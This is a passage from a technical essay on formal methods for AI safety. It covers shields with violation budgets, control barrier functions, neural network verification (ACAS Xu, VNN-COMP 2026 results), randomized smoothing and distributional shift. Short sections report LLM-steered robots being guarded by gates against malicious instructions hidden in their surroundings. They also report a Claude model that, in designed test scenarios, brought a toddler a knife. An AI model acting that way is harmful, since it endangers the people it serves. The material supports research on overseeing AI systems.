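1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The robot will probably fall even though each action respects the limit, so limiting each action does not limit the whole run.

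Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk over the whole run with a "violation budget", the probability of a violation that the robot may still incur. For each action, a fall counts as 1, and every other possible outcome receives a new budget. Each new budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from the new state, so that the robot can continue. The shield permits the action only if the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is no larger than the current budget.

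Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05 for the whole run and can stay away from the stairs at no risk. If it backs away from the landing and is left with a budget v, then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × v ≤ 0.05

so v can be at most about 0.0404. A second visit reduces the budget to 0.0307. After five visits about 0.001 remains, which is too little for a sixth, and the robot has to avoid the landing for the rest of the run. Its total chance of falling is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%.

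The budget also allows some random choices. On its first visit, the robot could mop with probability 4/9 and otherwise back away, which makes its chance of falling exactly 0.05. This choice uses the whole budget, so the robot would then have to stay away from the stairs. Under a limit on the risk of each action, the robot could never have mopped there.

### Shields for partly unknown environments

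These calculations assume that a learning robot's designers know the probabilities 0.1 and 0.01, but they often don't. They could estimate the probabilities from data and treat the estimates as exact, but a shield built on an estimate that is too low will permit actions it should block.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range that contains each probability's true value with high confidence, and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. They prove that, with the same confidence, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit in the real environment. The shield becomes less restrictive as more data are collected.

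For the landing, a standard 95% interval for the chance of falling while backing away gives these results:

| Simulated attempts | Falls | Upper end of the range | Visits allowed by a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.4% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 4 |
| Probability known exactly | – | 1.0% | 5 |

A full shield needs wider ranges than these, because all of them must be correct at once.

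Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in six small simulated environments. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used ranges. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, set the overall confidence at 95%, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but at small and moderate sample sizes it frequently missed the required level of safety, such as at least a 95% probability of avoiding a ghost throughout a version of Pacman. The shields based on ranges met their safety thresholds. They reduced the learner's reward when data were scarce, but the reduction shrank as the samples increased, until the results came close to those with the true probabilities. In a version of Pacman where moves sometimes went astray, the smallest samples left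 so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the threshold.

The experiments support the safety claim less strongly than the theorem does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety over 15 episodes at a time, too few to confirm a 95% success rate. In four of the six environments, the specification required the agent to stay safe with only 50% probability. That threshold is reasonable for testing the mathematics, but hardly anyone would accept it for a robot working near stairs.

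The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this exploration in a simulator. One environment is a grid of 225 cells with five actions, so 20,000 samples of each combination would come to 22.5 million. If the simulator's stairs are less slippery than the real ones, the ranges will be narrow but wrong.

Sampling can't show that an event is impossible either. A robot might back away 20,000 times without hitting a glass door and hit one on the next attempt. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The guarantee doesn't cover events rarer than that minimum.

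### Continuous motion

Grids suit board games better than moving machines, whose position and speed vary continuously. Control theory offers an equivalent of the winning region called a control barrier function. This is a function h that gives each state x a safety score, with h(x) ≥ 0 for the states the robot may occupy. A controller then permits only actions for which the next score satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

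where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, the robot can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. A score that starts at or above zero can then never become negative. When the learner proposes a forbidden action, the controller usually substitutes the closest permitted one.

For a robot moving towards the stairs, a suitable score is the distance to the edge minus the distance it needs to stop:

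h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the edge, v the speed and b the robot's maximum braking. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the edge, its score is 0.5. Full braking keeps the score constant, so the robot always has at least one permitted action.

An engineer has to find a function with this last property, which is easy for straight-line braking but can be very hard for a walking machine. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one directly. For each state, it calculates how close the robot would ever come to the edge if it always made the best possible move while disturbances, such as a sloping floor, opposed it as strongly as the model allows. These values satisfy a differential equation, which a computer usually solves on a grid of points. The states with non-negative values form the winning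 region for continuous motion.

The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, a robot described by four variables (two coordinates, a heading and a speed) needs a grid of 100 million points. Adding two joint angles for the arm that holds the mop raises this to a trillion.

Learned certificates avoid the need for a grid. Researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier function and penalise it wherever the inequality fails. Training checks only sampled states, so the network is only a candidate until a verifier proves that the inequality holds for every state in the region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again.

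A related approach uses Lyapunov functions, which must decrease as the system runs. These certificates avoid the grid, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the guarantees of such methods can depend on the accuracy of a learned estimate of danger and of a simplified model of the system's motion. Engineers therefore have another network to check.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

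All these methods rely on a model that may stop matching reality. Fulton and Platzer addressed this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). They start with a machine-checked proof about a model that combines differential equations for the physics with the choices open to the controller. They then use the proof to derive two checks that run alongside the learner. The first tests whether the chosen action is among those the proof covers, and the second tests whether the resulting movement is one the model allows.

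As long as both checks succeed, the proof applies and the learner explores only actions proved safe. If the observed movement doesn't fit the model, the proof no longer shows that those actions are safe, so Fulton and Platzer let the learner try others. The learner then stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions that the model describes. In a 2019 paper, Fulton and Platzer start with several candidate models, discard those that observations contradict, and permit only actions that are safe in all the remaining models.

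The check can still detect an error too late. Suppose the floor near the stairs is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.25 metres per second squared, half of what its model assumes. At 1 metre per second, it needs 2 metres to stop. The first measurement after it starts to brake will reveal the error, but if the edge is 1.5 metres away, braking cannot prevent the fall. A more cautious model would have assumed a wet floor and made the robot slower everywhere.

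### Robots controlled by language models

Much of the exploration that now worries engineers happens after training, when a general-purpose language model steers a robot through unrehearsed tasks. A shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it can guard these systems too. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies one to a four-legged robot. A language model turns spoken or written requests into high-level actions, and an automatically constructed shield filters them in real time. The shield's rules can refer to numbers, which it treats as bitvectors (fixed-length strings of bits).

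In August 2026, NVIDIA's OpenShell Research published a post on the subject, *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* A month later, Watson (2026) described similar logical tools for software agents' permissions in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*.

In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with physical robots, and found generally high rates of harm. His remedy places three gates between the model and the robot, one each for reviewing the task, each action and each irreversible operation. A second AI model makes the decisions at these gates, using images of the scene and a written safety policy. The gates reduced harm for all six models, largely preserved their ability to complete tasks, and added little delay.

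The gates resemble a shield, but they have no formal guarantee, because the model that makes the decisions can be wrong. However, they can handle dangers that are hard to express in temporal logic. Huang's tasks, for example, include requests that the robot should refuse outright and malicious instructions hidden in its surroundings. A formally verified shield could enforce the few physical limits that matter most, and the gates could check everything else.

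### Where shields fail

A wrong model can disable a shield entirely. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any event that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the robot, because the proof only has to cover environments that fit the abstraction. After such an event, the finished shield enters a "paradise state" in which it permits every action. If it observed the water tank draining faster than the abstraction allows, it would stop protecting the tank when protection mattered most. Engineers can add an emergency stop for this case, but they need a separate argument that stopping is safe.

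A shield also needs accurate information about the robot's state. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. Real robots rely on sensors and recognition software. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models steering a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings; one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. But a shield that relied on the same mistaken picture of the room would not have stopped the robot from bringing the knife.

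A shield also cannot prevent harms that nobody listed, and each rule engineers add enlarges the computation. In the 225-cell grid, one rule says that an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the shield has to handle 4,950 combinations of cell and automaton state.

Researchers keep the number of states manageable by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The Pacman map has 28 free cells, which allow up to 2^28 arrangements of coins, or about 268 million, for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Coins affect the score but not the danger, so the shield from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignores them and needs only 4,624 states. Little can be left out for a robot in an office, because a chair, a cable or an open door can each change where it can safely go.

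Finally, the robot may reach a state in which no safe action is left. The theorem rules this out only for a robot that starts in the winning region and encounters nothing that its model leaves out. A hard push from a passer-by could send it towards the stairs too fast to stop. If the engineers model pushes of any strength, the winning region may shrink until the robot can't leave its charging station.

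## Proving how a neural network behaves on a bounded set of inputs

A shield can only keep the cleaning robot away from outlets that the robot detects, usually with a neural network. Engineers can't model everything that might appear in front of the camera, but they can study separately how the network behaves on a limited set of inputs.

Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is

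for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Here X takes the place of the environment model and Y the place of the specification. Both are easy to write down when the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. For camera images, researchers usually let X be a small neighbourhood of one example. Suppose x is a photograph of an outlet, f_k(x) is the network's score for label k, and the network chooses the label with the highest score. The network is robust at x with radius ε if

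for every x′ with max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε, argmax_k f_k(x′) = argmax_k f_k(x)

In words, the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. With 256 brightness levels, ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two levels in either direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so about 10^2147 images fall within this range, far too many to test.

This definition of robustness requires only that the network's label stay the same within a neighbourhood, not that the label be correct. A network that labels every image "carpet" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Neither measure covers a photograph outside the neighbourhoods, such as one of an outlet behind a chair.

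### A proof by hand

Most of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the robot is safe as long as y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in turn. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, although x1 and x2 can't each be larger than the other.

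A verifier can remove the impossible combination by splitting the problem in two. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim holds. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

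Passing bounds from layer to layer is called bound propagation. Branch and bound combines it with splitting. The verifier discards every case that the bounds already settle and splits the others further. The search is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum.

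Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Writing z for x1 − x2 gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The two occurrences of z cancel, so this proof needs no split. Interval arithmetic did not produce this cancellation because it kept only numeric bounds, which don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same z.

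The tool α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds of this kind and improves them automatically. It won the latest annual contest for such tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But in a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so the tool still has to split. Another way to tighten bounds is to run several incomplete verifiers in parallel and keep only the overlap of their intervals, as one framework reviewed by Newcomb and Ochoa does. The overlap contains all the true values because each interval does.

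### Why the worst case is hard

The inputs to a network's n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of signs, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the activation functions cause this exponential growth, while the rest of the network consists of linear formulas that solvers handle easily.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. The main step shows that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT. This logic problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute a clause as

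1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the results for all m clauses. The sum can reach m only if some choice of values satisfies every clause, so determining whether the network can ever output m solves the logic problem. A few extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1.

This result describes the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier. The competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools gave the right answer for every one of these networks.

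### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case comes from aviation. The proofs that Amodei and colleagues praised in 2016 were about ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to advise pilots when another aircraft comes too close. They didn't involve a neural network, because ACAS X looked up its advice in a table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their safety theorem in roughly this form:

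(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

L describes the positions and speeds for which the current advice is safe. In each round, the system either issues new advice, which must satisfy L, or keeps the old advice. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the encounter starts in the safe region, no run ends in a collision.

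The theorem depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts, and it simplifies the geometry. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the model surrounds each aircraft with a flat cylinder and considers a vertical slice of the sky. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and the 2022 method automates part of that work. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the other pilot as making independent decisions, including confused ones that get in the way.

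The theorem establishes which advice is safe in the model, but someone still has to compare the system's table of advice with it. When Jeannin and colleagues did so for a version of ACAS X, they found cases in which its advice conflicted with their theorem. Amodei and colleagues overstated the result when they wrote that the entire system had been verified.

Engineers introduced neural networks in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which recommends turns. Its table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system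 issues the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks take continuous inputs and could still fail between the tested points.

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

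Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The main results were these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unsettled | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
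| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unsettled | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

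Reluplex also proved three more properties, each for a single network.

In the first of the two violations, the networks tended to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the specification had been wrong. In the second, the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The verifier can't determine whether the specification or the network is wrong, because that is a matter of validation.

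Katz and colleagues also measured robustness around five arbitrary inputs. Proof time rose steeply with the size of the neighbourhood. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. They also wanted to prove a stronger property, called global robustness, which covers every input. This requires analysing two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks. Until a new version appeared in 2026, the specification language used in the competition could not express a property that applies one network twice.

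### What verifiers can do in 2026

ACAS Xu has become an easy benchmark. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a time limit of 116 seconds per combination. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per proof for the first property in the table. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, proved it for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the difference.

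Ladner and colleagues report results for 24 benchmarks in the main part of the competition. In total, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Its results on a selection of benchmarks show where the difficulties lie:

| Benchmark | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The advice is right in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve | A learned safety certificate is valid in all states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
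| VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | The label survives a tiny movement of the camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Specially trained image networks | Same | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |

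The percentage of solved problems is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the problems, and some deliberately remove the easy ones. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. All 18 VGG16 problems were solvable, while no tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks.

Some of the proved properties are also very weak. The MetaRoom proofs cover camera movements of distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A cleaning robot's camera moves further than that whenever the robot rolls over a cable. The certificates in Cersyve matter more for safety, since a shield can use functions of this kind to block dangerous actions, and the proofs cover the whole state space. But the systems in Cersyve have only two to six variables.

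The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Unlike AI-written proofs about ordinary software, most neural network verifiers' results don't include steps that an independent checker can examine. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that none exists, users generally have to trust the program. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

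The results show why they are needed. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN with one error, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Wrong proofs can also go unnoticed. On a benchmark of 200 problems about small image networks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find an attack, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false claim. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but it made ten errors elsewhere in the competition.

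### The price in accuracy

Verifiers do best on networks trained with verification in mind, where the training rewards tight bounds as well as correct labels. Konstantin Kaulen created one of the competition's benchmarks from six such networks. He tested each network on 10,000 images, giving the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
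|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of object, and networks trained without this constraint label well over 95% of its images correctly. A robot that needed proofs against changes of eight brightness levels would misidentify about four objects in ten under normal conditions, in return for a guarantee on about a third of all objects. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, give this loss of ordinary accuracy as a reason few people use certified training.

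The last column shows how computing time limits what researchers can learn. For changes of two levels, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%. The range for the standard network is 66.0% to 72.6%. Because the ranges overlap, these results don't show which network is more robust.

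### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty in order to handle larger networks. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for this procedure. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network returns a certain label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then that label remains the most common one for every image within the distance

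R = σ · z(p)

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the leading label can lose only a limited share of its votes, however the network behaves.

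With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Changing every value in an image by two brightness levels moves it a distance of 0.43 if the image has 3,072 values, which is within the guarantee. If the image has 150,528 values, the distance is 3.0, far beyond the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues certified the right label for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that distance is a change of about a third of one brightness level per value.

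The probability p has to be estimated by sampling. If all N noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least δ^(1/N) with confidence 1 − δ, by the same calculation as for the robot's failure-free cleaning sessions. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this gives p ≥ 0.99993 and a distance of 3.8σ. Doubling the distance with the same noise would take hundreds of trillions of copies. Stronger noise can increase the distance without more copies, but it makes the objects harder to recognise.

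Smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it only requires running the network. But the guarantee applies to the voting procedure, so the robot would have to classify thousands of noisy copies every time it looked for an outlet. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, offer a different statistical method called conformal inference. The NNV team uses it because it works better on large networks, although its guarantees are only probabilistic.

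### Proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks discussed so far. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing the sign of each ReLU's input no longer leaves a linear function.

The 200 disputed problems in the competition involve two transformers, with two and three layers, that classify small images. Their designers simplified them to make verification possible, but α,β-CROWN still settled only 123 of the problems, for changes of a single brightness level. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that a language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition has.

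Some work has dealt with text. Shi and colleagues (2020) certified small transformers that judge whether a review is positive, allowing slight changes to the numbers that represent one or two of its words. In September 2026 the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT published a method aimed at large GPT models.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. They hoped this understanding would shorten proofs, as it does for ordinary programs. They tested the idea on 151 tiny transformers, each trained to output the largest number in a short list.

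The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, lists, and each further position multiplies the count by 64. Most of this work can be avoided with an explanation of how the network computes its output. If attention concentrates on the largest number and the rest of the network copies it to the output, a proof can bound how much the other numbers interfere without trying all their combinations.

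Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind, which established lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Proofs that relied on more understanding of the network were shorter, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for the same length of proof. But shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. An explanation treats part of the network's weights as noise. This noise mostly cancels out in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which it always pushes towards the wrong answer. These worst-case errors accumulate through the calculation.

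Later studies extended the idea to other small networks. Yip and colleagues (2024) examined transformers that had learned modular (clock) addition. They found that one layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve. They used this to bound the layer's output without checking every input. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned operations from group theory. For nearly half of them, a proof based on an explanation of how the network works guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took less than a third as long as checking every input.

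All these tasks have an exact definition of the right answer and few enough inputs for a computer to check them all. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole language model. The noise problem is also likely to get worse in larger networks, which have more places for unexplained errors to build up.

### Small changes and harmful sentences

Faster verifiers would not solve another problem with language. Small changes to the input are a poor model of what can go wrong. A slightly brightened photograph of an outlet still shows an outlet, but a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Suppose the owner tells the robot, "Throw out the wrappers, not the phones." Swapping the two nouns gives the opposite instruction in exactly the same words. If a neighbourhood contained both sentences, proving that the robot responds to them in the same way would prove that it makes a mistake. Conversely,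 "I'd like to keep the phones, but the wrappers can go" means the same as the original but shares few words with it. Someone trying to get a harmful answer from a model can likewise rephrase the request completely.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, is an attempt to build neighbourhoods from meaning instead. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The benchmark's designers took sentences from each subject and produced variants with the same meaning by changing letters or words and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They used another network, Sentence-BERT, to convert each variant into a list of numbers, and reduced each list to 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of a sentence. The property requires the network to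 give every point in the box the right label.

Two tools settled all 1,080 boxes. They proved the property for 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662, even though the networks had been trained to be robust on these boxes. It is hard to say how serious the failures are, because a counterexample is a point in a 30-dimensional space and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would place there. The proofs may not apply to a new paraphrase, because it may fall outside the box. They also cover only the final classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and not the much larger Sentence-BERT that supplies its input.

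These classifiers at least have a simple set Y, since each input has one correct label. A language model that writes its own answers needs a specification of which answers are acceptable. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest requiring similar answers to similar prompts, but a model that always gave the same dangerous advice would pass. To rule out harmful answers, someone would have to define them precisely and take account of the circumstances. For example, "Use plenty of water" is good advice for a robot mopping a tiled floor but dangerous for one cleaning around an electrical outlet.

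## Distributional shift: when inputs leave the range that was proved

Suppose the cleaning robot was trained in warehouses and is then moved to an office with rugs, a dog and a different brand of cleaning fluid. Proofs about its network cover only tiny changes to chosen photographs, and almost none of the images it takes in the office will be that similar to any of those photographs. Its owner would rather have a guarantee about the office as a whole, such as a limit on the share of objects the robot will misidentify there.

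Let p0 be the distribution that produced the training data and p\* the distribution the system encounters in use. Both are over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer. Engineers have many labelled examples from p0 but usually none from p\* until the system is deployed, and after that they mostly collect inputs without labels. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to do well on p\* most of the time and to detect when it is doing badly.

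### Covariate shift

The usual starting point is an assumption called covariate shift. Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between input and answer stays the same:

p0(y | x) = p\*(y | x)

The office may have more carpet than the warehouse, for example, but an image of carpet still means carpet. Engineers can then estimate the robot's error in the office from warehouse data alone, by giving each example the weight w(x) = p\*(x)/p0(x). The estimate is right on average because

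E_p0[w(x) · error(x, y)] = E_p\*[error(x, y)]

Suppose 90% of the warehouse images show tiles and 10% show carpet, and the robot misjudges 1% of the tiles and 5% of the carpets. Its error in the warehouse is 1.4%. If half the office floor is carpet, weighting tile images by 0.56 and carpet images by 5 gives an estimated error of 3%.

Importance weighting works badly when the office is full of things that were rare in the warehouse. If carpet appears in half the office images but only one in a thousand warehouse images, each warehouse image with carpet gets a weight of 500. A set of 10,000 warehouse images contains about ten of them, and by the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the set is equivalent to about 40 unweighted images. Something that never appeared in the warehouse would need an infinite weight.

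The covariate shift assumption may also be false. Suppose yellow bottles held floor soap in the warehouse, but the office's supplier sells acid in identical yellow bottles. The images are the same as before, so examining x cannot reveal the change. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption untestable because it concerns y, which nobody observes in use. They consider this a particular problem for safety because the system could fail silently. Some other assumptions are easier to test because they also restrict what the images can look like. One example is the assumption that objects change in frequency but each kind keeps its appearance.

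### Guarantees for a whole set of distributions

A cruder bound needs no assumption about what stays the same. Let A be the set of pairs (x, y) that the system gets wrong, so that its error is p0(A) in training conditions and p\*(A) in use. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set B:

d = max over B of |p\*(B) − p0(B)|

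Since A is one of these sets,

p\*(A) ≤ p0(A) + d

If the error is 1% under p0 and the distance is 0.05, the error in use is at most 6%. The error can come close to this bound. If one office image in twenty shows something entirely new and the robot gets all of those wrong, the distance is 0.05 and the error is 5.95%.

Nobody can certify d before deployment, because there are no data from p\* yet. Even afterwards, the data only give a lower bound on d. Suppose a classifier trained to tell the two places apart labels 40% of the office images and 10% of the warehouse images as "office". The distributions then differ by 0.3 on that set of images, so d is at least 0.3. If the classifier finds no difference, a better one still might, and no classifier given only images could detect the acid in the yellow bottles. Of the three questions about a proof, only the one about the environment has no answer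 here, since the property is easy to write down and the computation is a single addition.

Distributionally robust optimisation builds the uncertainty into training. It chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise

max over q with D(q, p0) ≤ ρ of E_q[loss(θ)]

where D is some measure of distance. The distributions q form a ball of radius ρ around p0, and the worst loss in the ball is a guarantee for all of them. How useful this is depends on which distributions the ball contains:

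- **Total variation.** The ball includes new kinds of input, however strange, up to a frequency of ρ. The worst error is the ordinary error plus ρ, so a designer who only counts errors gains nothing over ordinary training.
- **Limited reweighting.** No pair may become more than 1/a times as common as it was. The ball then covers every subgroup that makes up at least a share a of the training data, and the error can grow by a factor of at most 1/a. With a = 0.2, an error of 1% could rise to 5%. The dog is not covered if there were no dogs in the training data.
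- **Wasserstein distance.** This measures how far the training examples would have to move, on average, to turn p0 into q. The ball contains slightly altered versions of familiar images, much as perturbation proofs do, but a dog is usually too far from any of them to appear often.

Someone also has to choose ρ, and without data from the office this is a guess.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the robot reports a set of labels for each object, such as {wrapper} or {wrapper, phone}, and the guarantee limits how often the true label is missing from the set. Engineers take n labelled images that the network has not trained on and compute a score s(x, y) for each, which is high when the network rates the true label as implausible. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α) as a threshold, where α is the miss rate they will tolerate.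 The robot then reports every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If a new image comes from the same distribution, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among the others, so the robot includes the true label with probability at least 90%. This holds for any network, although a bad one will report long lists. The 90% guarantee is only an average over all objects. If 5% of the objects are phones, the robot could miss every phone and still meet the target.

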